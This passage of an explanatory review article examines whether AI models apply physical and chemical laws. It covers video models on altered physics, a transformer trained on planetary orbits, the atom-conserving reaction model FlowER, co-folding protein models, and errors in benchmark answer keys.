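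Some open models scored well under the new laws, probably by copying the written answers in the examples. Qwen2-VL scored above 90% in nearly all the altered scenarios. When the researchers replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated videos and kept the text, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of cases.

The researchers also replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones that showed the format, and accuracy fell sharply for almost every model. This drop is hard to interpret, because a model that copies answers from the examples would have copied the random ones. Ten people who saw the example videos without any answers scored above 90% in many scenarios.

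### Separating what a model sees from what it expects

*InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, October 2026) directly measured how much the video contributes. The benchmark has 15,229 questions about 3,382 simulated videos. Some videos follow normal physics, and others change one or two of six factors: gravity's direction, gravity's strength, friction, bounciness, air drag, and a force that pushes moving objects sideways.

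Each model answered the same questions with no video, with frames in order and with the same frames shuffled. Two further settings used versions of the videos re-rendered by a video generator. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% without video, 55.9% with frames in order and 43.8% with shuffled frames, so it used the motion. Qwen3.8-27B gained less, rising from 36.5% to 43.2%.

One task asks which aspect of physics differs from normal, and "none" is always an option. The table shows how often models chose "none". The figures for normal scenes follow from each model's overall score and its score on altered scenes.

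| Model | "None" on altered scenes, no video | "None" on altered scenes, with video | "None" on normal scenes, with video | Names the altered factor, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95% | 64% | 91% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 10% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 5% | 14% | 53% |

Qwen3.8-27B chose "none" for most altered scenes even after seeing them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher on those scenes, but it also missed the correct answer, "none", on 63% of the normal ones. If any answer other than "none" counts as a rejection, both models have a balanced accuracy of about 64%, so they were about equally good at telling altered physics from normal physics and differed mainly in how often they chose "none". Qwen3.8-27B also had to reply within 256 tokens (short pieces of text), whereas the GPT models had 16,000.

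Models were also better at recognising which factor had changed than by how much. In another task, the model sees two videos from the same altered world and decides whether a third comes from it too. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86% of the third videos that came from the same world. When the third video changed the same factor by a different amount, the model was right 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

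Other parts of the benchmark provide weaker evidence. On numerical questions, a rule that always gives the same few numbers scored 58.4%, more than any of the six models the researchers compared it with, even when those models saw the video. The researchers chose the rule after seeing the correct answers, so its score is a best case for guessing. Some questions also ask about exact moments, although the frames have no timestamps.

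### Is it sensible to trust real physics?

A physicist who saw one ball pass through another would suspect a camera trick before giving up the idea that balls are solid. A model that still answers from real physics after two or three strange clips may be responding just as sensibly. If so, its failure on the test is poor evidence that it can only repeat familiar patterns.

As a control, Dong Zhang warned the models that the physics might not match what they knew and told them to treat the observations as given. None of the eight failures to find Decay World's rule came from a model refusing to accept that world. Trust in real physics also doesn't explain the wrong ratios well, because a model that trusted real physics would have predicted that a frictionless flywheel keeps its speed, and no model did.

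InPhyRe includes a different control, in which a large, light object bounces off a small, heavy one. This looks odd but breaks no law. Most models did worse on it than on ordinary collisions, and Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that models' rejection of impossible events cannot explain the general drop. That is reasonable for the open models. But GPT-4.1 Mini scored 90% on this scenario and 5% when an object kept its speed after a collision, as we would expect from a model that relies on real physics. The control therefore does not rule out rejection of impossible events as the explanation for that model's errors.

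Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, measured how much a warning helps models discover altered laws of physics. They let 12 models experiment in simulated rooms, 14 of which had one altered law, without giving them a task or a hint. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%) and the other 11 models in none. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%), an increase that could be chance. In a room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for inventing altered laws or giving unsupported explanations.

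An altered law may also be harder to find. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave nine models four preset observations of each law and asked for the exact formula behind them. On average, the models recovered 58.6% of famous laws and none of the altered versions. Four observations are enough to confirm a formula the model already knows, but many unfamiliar formulas could fit them. The researchers therefore repeated the test with laws from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models recovered 21.3% of these laws and 8.9% of their altered versions, so the gap was much smaller when the original law was also unfamiliar.

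When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments, it recovered 16.7% of the altered recent laws but only 1.7% of the altered famous ones. This suggests that knowing the real law can make an altered version harder to discover. Another possible explanation is that the altered famous laws were harder to work out, since the researchers altered the two sets by different procedures.

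## A model trained on planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained from scratch on simulated planetary orbits had learned the law of gravity. Kang and colleagues also trained from scratch, but on simulated balls.

They chose planets because of the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also explains the tides and the path of a cannonball. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa points out that both men's models predicted orbits well, but only Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks.

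The training data covered 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters. It received the coordinates of each body at intervals of a week or six months, but no masses, speeds or forces, and learned to predict the next position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last known position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

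### Checking an orbit by its energy

Two quantities stay constant as a planet circles a much heavier star. Per kilogram of planet, they are

E = v²/2 − GM/r (energy)

L = x·v_y − y·v_x (angular momentum)

where v is the planet's speed, r its distance from the star, M the star's mass and G the gravitational constant. The star is at the origin, the planet is at (x, y), and v_x and v_y are the two components of its velocity.

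In units where GM = 1, a planet at distance 1 from its star with a sideways speed of 1.0 has energy 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and angular momentum 1, so its orbit is circular. If a model predicts that the planet will soon be at the same distance with a sideways speed of 1.1, its energy would be 0.605 − 1 = −0.395 and its angular momentum 1.1. Only the star's gravity acts on the planet, so neither quantity should change, and the prediction must be wrong. On the predicted orbit, the planet's year would be 42% longer and its farthest point 53% further from the star. A planet at the wrong point of the right orbit would still pass this check.

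A model can predict each step well and still fail to keep energy constant. A one-step test starts the model from true positions every time, so its mistakes do not carry over, but in a long forecast it starts from its own earlier predictions. If the model made the planet on the circular orbit 0.1% too fast at each step, the planet's energy would drift from −0.5 to about −0.41 in 100 steps, and its orbit would be about 22% larger.

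In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicted exact coordinates. Its errors started small but grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the forecasts much more stable.

Building an energy function into a network slows the drift in energy but does not stop it. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) tested networks that learn an energy function and derive the motion from it. When the forecast became five times longer, their energy drift rose from 0.009 to 0.035, while the comparison networks' drift rose from 0.039 to 0.204.

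Another approach is to teach the model about the invariant during training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer much like Vafa's and also had it output each planet's angular momentum. Its forecasts improved, even though it did not use this output to make them. But the team warns that a model can get better at predicting a physical quantity without making better long forecasts.

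### The force laws

Vafa and colleagues' accuracy figures are for predicted positions. To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's force, they fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small new dataset. This gave the true force on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the recorded positions, and the model predicted the force at the others poorly.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

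| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas leave out distance and can only give values between 0.54 and 1. In the first, a heavier star pulls less. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The predictions may instead have followed no law, and the search may have fitted a different formula to the noise each time. In either case, the model had not applied Newton's law.

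For comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in every sample. This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because a light planet and a heavy one follow the same path, so positions reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass. But the missing information about mass can't explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move visibly. The formula from that model was m₁/e^r, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

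Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not recover Newton's law from the models' predictions either. These models can state the law when asked, so this is another case of knowing a rule without applying it. Newer models may do better, since the ones in the SciGame tests recovered more than half of the famous laws.

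### The inductive-bias probe

The force test is one case of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive-bias probe. Any learner that sees a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. If a model relies on the quantities in Newton's laws, its guesses on a new task should depend on those quantities.

In the simplest case, a walker starts at square 1 on a line of five squares, and the model reads a list of the walker's moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state.

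- Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
- Fine-tune the model on a few lists of moves with the label of the final square.
- Ask for the labels of other lists, and repeat with new random labels many times.

A model that tracks the square gives the same label to lists that end on the same square, and often gives different labels to lists that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score these two behaviors separately, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every list the label "0" would be perfect on the first, just as a model that rejects everything has a perfect rejection rate.

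An orbit's state consists of the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses. The researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these numbers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

A transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello also did badly. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the same network scored 0.71 and 0.84 without training. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the board, the drawn board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The models had apparently learned little beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

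Training can help a model even if it scores low on the probe. On a new task, judging which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Fitting random labels to boards is an unnatural task, and a model may do it badly even if it has learned a good deal about the board.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the failure to the test. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it may destroy what the model had learned. Instead, they left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. They compared the two methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the original training data.

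| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After fine-tuning, the parts of the network that had changed most held less information about the planet's speed and distance, but no less about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass, whereas its mass had varied in the original training. This is a good explanation for the failure on our own solar system, where all the planets share one star, but it is less convincing for the 10,000 solar systems, unless their stars also all had the same mass.

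Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover term, without the product of the masses, so the probe did not find Newton's law exactly. The 0.91 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which layer to probe by its results on the same 50 test sets.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that the network holds information about the force, while Vafa and colleagues show that it does not use that information when it learns a new task from a few examples. The second result would matter more to a scientist who wanted to fine-tune the model for a new problem.

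### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu and colleagues found a more basic fault in the model that Vafa's team released. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues passed the points of a circular orbit through the model's table of bins, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions this badly will have difficulty computing the planets' distances, let alone the squares of those distances.

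They then trained small transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the model received. They used linear probes to look for the quantities that describe the ellipse's shape, which Kepler's method needs, and those that describe the force, which Newton's method needs. A score of 1 means the probe reads the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
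|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model with the longer view made better forecasts, so the most accurate predictor was the one that seemed to fit curves.

The second model's high score for force is less surprising than it first appears. On the circular orbit above, a planet's x-coordinate at three moments 0.2 time units apart is 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. The change in the second interval minus the change in the first is −0.0399, and dividing by 0.2² gives an acceleration of −0.997, almost exactly the true value of −1. To predict the third position from the first two, a model must therefore compute the force in some form, whether or not it has discovered a law that it could apply elsewhere.

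### Information that a model holds but does not use

A linear probe may read a quantity that the network never uses, so the caution about probing video generators applies to orbits too. Vafa and colleagues add that probes may be able to read several different descriptions of the state from the same model, but they can't show which one the model relies on.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested directly whether a network uses the energy it encodes. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a probe could read the energy perfectly from the network's activity. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded the energy with the same part from a different state, and the prediction hardly changed. In a similar test on orbits, the probe score was 0.80, and swapping the energy again had almost no effect.

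A model that ignores energy is not necessarily flawed. Programs that simulate orbits calculate each step from position, velocity and force, and astronomers compute the energy afterwards to check the result. When Liao and Cao trained a new output to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy, the same swap strongly changed the answer. This is almost what one would expect, since they had trained the output to read energy. In the first finding, the swap can also underestimate how much the network relies on energy, because a network may encode energy in several places, and replacing one copy leaves the others in use.

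The same caution applies to much larger models. Walrus, a physics model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on 19 kinds of simulation, including fluids and plasmas. *Physics Steering* (2025) looked for directions in Walrus's activity that correspond to physical concepts, then changed the activity along them to see whether the output changed to match. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) studies the same model and examines whether researchers are reading their own expectations into features that merely look consistent.

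The strongest evidence for a recognisable method inside a physics transformer comes from a simpler system than an orbit. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied transformers that predict the motion of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. They listed the known ways to calculate this motion and looked in the network for the intermediate values each would produce, requiring evidence that these values were present and that they influenced the output. They conclude that the transformers use the matrix exponential method, which multiplies the position and velocity by a fixed grid of four numbers to get the next position and velocity.

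For a frictionless spring in suitable units, a weight at position 1 with velocity 0 moves in 0.1 time units to position cos 0.1 = 0.995, with velocity −sin 0.1 = −0.0998. Its energy, half the sum of the squares of its position and velocity, is 0.5 before and after. The squares of the sine and cosine of any angle add up to 1, so a network that multiplies position and velocity by the exact sines and cosines conserves energy at every step without calculating it.

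## Predicted chemical reactions and protein structures

A transformer that predicts the motion of a weight on a spring conserves energy only if it learns the right sines and cosines in training. Developers can also design a model so that it cannot break a conservation law. In chemistry, researchers have trained both kinds of model on the same data.

### Balancing a reaction

A chemical reaction rearranges atoms without creating or destroying any. When acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, combines with methylamine, the products are N-methylacetamide and water.

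| | Carbon | Hydrogen | Nitrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Methylamine | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| *Total before* | *3* | *9* | *1* | *2* |
| N-methylacetamide | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Total after* | *3* | *9* | *1* | *2* |

Many models treat reaction prediction as translation. They take the starting molecules as text and output the products in the same notation, called SMILES, which represents each atom by its chemical symbol and usually leaves out the hydrogens. For example, acetic acid, CC(=O)O, and methylamine, CN, react to form N-methylacetamide, CC(=O)NC, and water, O. If a model drops the last letter of the first product, it outputs CC(=O)N, which is a real molecule, acetamide, but has one carbon and two hydrogen atoms too few. If the model drops the lone O, the water is missing.

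### A table of electrons

*Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (Joung, Fong and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced FlowER, a model that cannot lose atoms in this way. FlowER represents molecules as a bond-electron matrix, a format that the chemist Ivar Ugi promoted in the 1970s. The matrix is a table with one row and one column for each atom. Each entry on the diagonal is the number of electrons that an atom does not share, and each other entry is the number of bonds between two atoms.

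The table below shows a hydroxide ion (one oxygen, one hydrogen) picking up a proton to become water. Arrows mark the entries that change.

| | Oxygen | First hydrogen | Second hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 6 → 4 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| First hydrogen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second hydrogen | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each bond appears twice, once in each atom's row, so it counts as two electrons. The entries add up to 8 before and after the reaction, and the changes (−2, +1 and +1) add up to zero.

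FlowER's network predicts only the changes, and its design forces them to add up to zero. The rows stay the same, so no atom can appear or vanish. The predicted values can be fractions, so ordinary rounding could still lose an electron. For example, 5.2, 1.4 and 1.4 add up to 8 but round to 5, 1 and 1. FlowER therefore uses a rounding method that preserves the total.

### How often other models broke the law

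Joung and colleagues broke reactions from US patents into about 1.4 million small, balanced steps. They trained FlowER and two versions of Graph2SMILES, a model that writes products as text, on these steps. One version of Graph2SMILES wrote out every hydrogen.

| | FlowER | Graph2SMILES | Graph2SMILES with hydrogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is a valid molecule | About 95% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Keeps all atoms other than hydrogen | Guaranteed | 31.4% | 30.1% |
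| Also keeps all protons and electrons | Guaranteed | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| First-choice pathway is correct | 88.8% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

A pathway is the full sequence of steps from the starting molecules to the product. The last two rows seem to contradict each other. A correct step always balances, so a model that is right 92% of the time cannot be losing atoms in most of its first choices. The conservation figures probably include many lower-ranked guesses, or the pathway score may ignore by-products. The text models matched FlowER on familiar reactions despite their unbalanced output.

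FlowER did better when each model could offer two or more pathways. But *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* reports that Chemformer, another text model, slightly outperformed a larger FlowER after training on the same data. The right answer was among Chemformer's first five guesses 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.13% for FlowER.

Conserving atoms is useful even where it doesn't raise accuracy. Chemists can calculate the energy of each step in a pathway to see which route is easier, but only if the atoms are the same throughout. Joung and colleagues calculated the energies along FlowER's ten-step pathways for one reaction with two known products. Chemists had obtained these products in a ratio of 8 to 2, and the calculation favoured the main one. The pathways from Graph2SMILES lost atoms, so the same calculation was impossible.

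### Unfamiliar reactions

The researchers then tested FlowER on 12 types of reaction absent from its training data. Its first-choice pathway was right more than 90% of the time for some types and never for others. It did well where the steps resembled steps it had seen in other reactions. After further training on only 32 examples of each type, it scored above 80% on 11 of the 12.

The exception was transamidation, in which an amine replaces part of an amide. Many mixtures in the training data contained amides and amines that did not react with each other, and Joung and colleagues suspect that FlowER learned to predict no reaction between them. On 22,000 patented reactions from 2024 that fitted no standard type, a narrow search with FlowER found the recorded product for 351, or 1.6%.

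FlowER conserved every atom and electron even in its failed predictions. An untrained copy with random weights would do the same, so perfect conservation is no evidence that FlowER learned anything about chemistry. A prediction that no reaction occurs would also conserve every atom and electron, just as a motionless ball in a generated video conserves energy.

To find out what FlowER has learned, researchers have to test something its design does not guarantee. One example is valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. Some of FlowER's invalid molecules had an oxygen atom with four bonds. Another example is the strength of bases, molecules that remove protons from other molecules. Joung and colleagues tested FlowER with 11 bases on a reaction that can start only if the base removes a particular proton. FlowER predicted the reaction for the bases strong enough to remove it, those with a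 pKa above 9, and not for the weaker ones.

This is better evidence of learning than conservation is, but it is partly circular, because the researchers had assigned the proton a pKa of 9 when they prepared the training data. FlowER also made a mistake that looks like pattern-matching. Sodium ethanethiolate, whose conjugate acid has a pKa of about 10, should have been a strong enough base to remove the proton, but FlowER predicted a different reaction. The researchers say this is because such sulphur compounds rarely act as bases in the training data.

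The constraint may have made learning easier. With only 500 training steps, FlowER got about 35% of steps right, while Graph2SMILES got almost none. But FlowER also begins with the starting molecules and predicts only what changes, whereas Graph2SMILES must write out every molecule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

### Blocking a binding site

Models that predict protein structures usually have no such guarantee. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on its surface, called the binding site. Biologists call the molecule that binds there a ligand. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, take the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula and predict the position of every atom in both.

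Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on binding sites altered so that the ligand should no longer fit or stick. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers tried three ways of replacing all 11 amino acids that touch ATP.

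- Removal: each becomes glycine, the smallest amino acid, so the pocket loses nearly everything that held ATP.
- Packing: each becomes phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should fill the pocket.
- Inversion: each becomes an amino acid of very different size and polarity. For example, a small alanine becomes a large tryptophan.

They also ran simulations based on the forces between atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

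| CDK2's binding site | ATP bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All four models find the right position, three of them closely |
| Removal | 42% | All four keep ATP in the same position |
| Packing | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 keep ATP inside the pocket, and the others still favour it |
| Inversion | 0% | The models keep ATP in the pocket, mostly in much the same position |

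The removal row is weak evidence against the models. ATP still touches the protein's backbone, and the simulation kept it bound two thirds as often as in the original, so leaving ATP in place may be correct. In the other two rows, the models' predictions clearly conflict with the simulation.

All four models had trained on the structure of CDK2 with ATP, so memorization could explain their answers. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, using a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four again put the ligand in nearly the same position every time. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed even on the unaltered protein.

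They also made the same three changes to a larger sample of 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. A prediction counts as right if the ligand is on average within 2 ångströms of its measured position, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. In more than half of the pairs that AlphaFold 3 had got right, it still placed the ligand in the same position after the change. Its confidence score was little help in spotting these errors. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the ligand was in the original position in 78% of the unaltered pairs and in 42% to 52% of the altered ones, depending on the change.

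### Atoms in the same place

Whether a ligand binds depends on a balance of energies, so a wrong prediction about binding does not necessarily break an invariant. An overlap between atoms, which chemists call a steric clash, breaks the invariant of solidity, as a ball does when it passes through a brick. Several of the predictions for packed and inverted pockets contained large clashes. Masters and colleagues describe these clashes but do not count them, so the study does not give a violation rate.

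The clashes show that no rule against overlap stopped the models from filling a familiar pocket. A likely reason they still filled it is their input. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and use the matches to predict the structure. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects that search, so the models receive almost the same input and predict almost the same structure.

When the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket. The University of Basel's announcement, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), omits this result and says that altering the ligands did not affect the models' predictions.

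In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it harder for the enzyme to hold the glucose. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first group, which the researchers describe as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose with one added group stayed bound 81% of the time and came loose only after the second, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early. Boltz-1 made the opposite mistake and left even the fully altered glucose close to its original position.

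### The reviewers' objections

The study's published *Peer Review File* contains a more basic objection. Developers built these models for proteins and ligands that are known to bind, so their failure to recognise a pair that doesn't bind is unsurprising. A model can put the ligand elsewhere on the protein's surface or report low confidence, but it must put the ligand somewhere and cannot answer "does not bind". In that respect the test resembles a prompt that demands a final answer to an impossible question.

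Another reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the changes weaken binding. The study relies instead on imperfect simulations, in which ATP was bound to the original CDK2 only 61% of the time. Faster physics-based methods did worse. In the researchers' reply to the reviewers, one of these methods predicted that ATP would bind more strongly to the packed pocket than to the original. Conventional docking software, which searches for the best-fitting position, put the ligand within 2.3 ångströms in the packed pocket and 2.7 in the original. It used structures predicted by the co-folding models, which may have left a convenient space for the ligand. Still, a program that explicitly calculates forces can also get these cases wrong.

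### Later tests

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made far larger changes. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with substitutions that should disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, which does not search for related proteins, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements, which fits the explanation that the search keeps AlphaFold 3's predictions fixed. But the team compared each prediction with the same model's earlier one, so a changed prediction is not necessarily correct.

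Evidence is mixed on the newer Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a ligand binds. Bret et al. found that its predictions of whether a compound was active did not respond to key changes in the binding site, or in some cases even to swapping in a different protein. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns* tested it on measured data for kinases, the family that includes CDK2, and some of their mutants. Its predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.81, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used only each drug's average strength. In *BoltzOmics*, the correlation for mutated proteins was 0.48 to 0.60, higher than docking software's (about 0.4 or less) but well below Boltz-2's roughly 0.75 for unmutated proteins.

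The kinds of mutation may explain part of the disagreement. Boltz-2 trained on 1.2 million measurements of binding strength, which come from proteins that chemists have made and tested. None of those proteins resembles one with a pocket filled with phenylalanine.

In November, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) sampled the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can predict, including those it rarely produces, because a single prediction shows only one of them. The samples included physically reasonable movements between shapes, but Boltz-2 too often produced shapes close to crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned some physics and memorised structures.

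### Removing the clashes

Developers can also add a constraint while a model generates its answer. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), Boltz offers a "steering" option that applies simple physical forces to the atoms, including one that pushes them apart when they come too close. AlphaFold 3 lacks this option but still predicts protein structures better. Steering only discourages violations, while FlowER's matrix makes them impossible. Unlike the ledger program that corrected models' balance sheets, steering acts before the answer is complete.

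Steering should reduce clashes, but it gives the model no information about whether a ligand binds. With the packed CDK2 pocket, a steered model could squeeze ATP between the rings or leave it at the entrance. Either structure could be wrong without any overlapping atoms, so a chemist checking it would lose the easiest sign of an error.

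## Comparison with question-answering benchmarks

A question-answering benchmark relies on its answer key, and people who recheck the keys of hard benchmarks have found many mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because models had scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, which made further progress hard to measure.

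*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It kept 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and set aside 689 whose correctness could not be settled. After the corrections, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had a faulty wording or answer. These gains imply that roughly a quarter of the questions had such a fault, so many of the 1,143 revisions probably changed only the accompanying explanations, which do not affect scores.

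The audit may also have missed errors. Besides consulting experts, the team had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for conflicts with the answer key. This helps find errors in the key when the models disagree with it, but not when they give the same wrong answer.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' physics reasoning, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had several defensible answers. One, about metal fatigue, required solvers to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model that chose 1 million would lose the point.

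The exam's makers have since released a cleaned version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar history. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems were 42% of the total, about eight times the earlier estimate.

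Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can give misleading scores if its questions and answers leak into a model's training data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, but it makes high scores from OpenAI's models harder to interpret.

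Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. Artificial Analysis now uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, because seven frontier models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts.

### What twin pairs add

Violation tests avoid some of these problems because researchers can generate new items and compute the correct responses. Yang and Wang wrote programs that produce engineering problems with new numbers. They kept a problem only if two independent methods agreed on every answer to one part in a million, and if other readings of the wording gave nearly the same result. The metal fatigue question would probably have failed the check on wording.

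A computed label is useless for testing a model if the text given to the model omits the evidence for that label. In 119 of the 1,942 faulty sets of accounts that Panda generated, the altered figure did not appear in that text. He relabelled these sets and left them out of the scores.

Twin pairs also limit what a model can gain from surface cues. If a model cannot detect the change that makes one item impossible, it will answer "possible" with the same probability, p, for both items. Its chance of getting both right is then p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

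Random guessing also scores 25% on questions with four options, but cues in the wording of such questions can raise the score much higher, as they did on many of the video benchmarks that Song and colleagues examined.

Ordinary benchmarks can gain part of this advantage by penalizing wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers and gives zero for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. But every question has an answer, so the test measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, not whether it rejects a false claim.

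### Solving and rejecting in the same models

Yang and Wang made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of score. They gave 14 models 25 ordinary problems to solve as well as the 30 pairs. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved, of 25 | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
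| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

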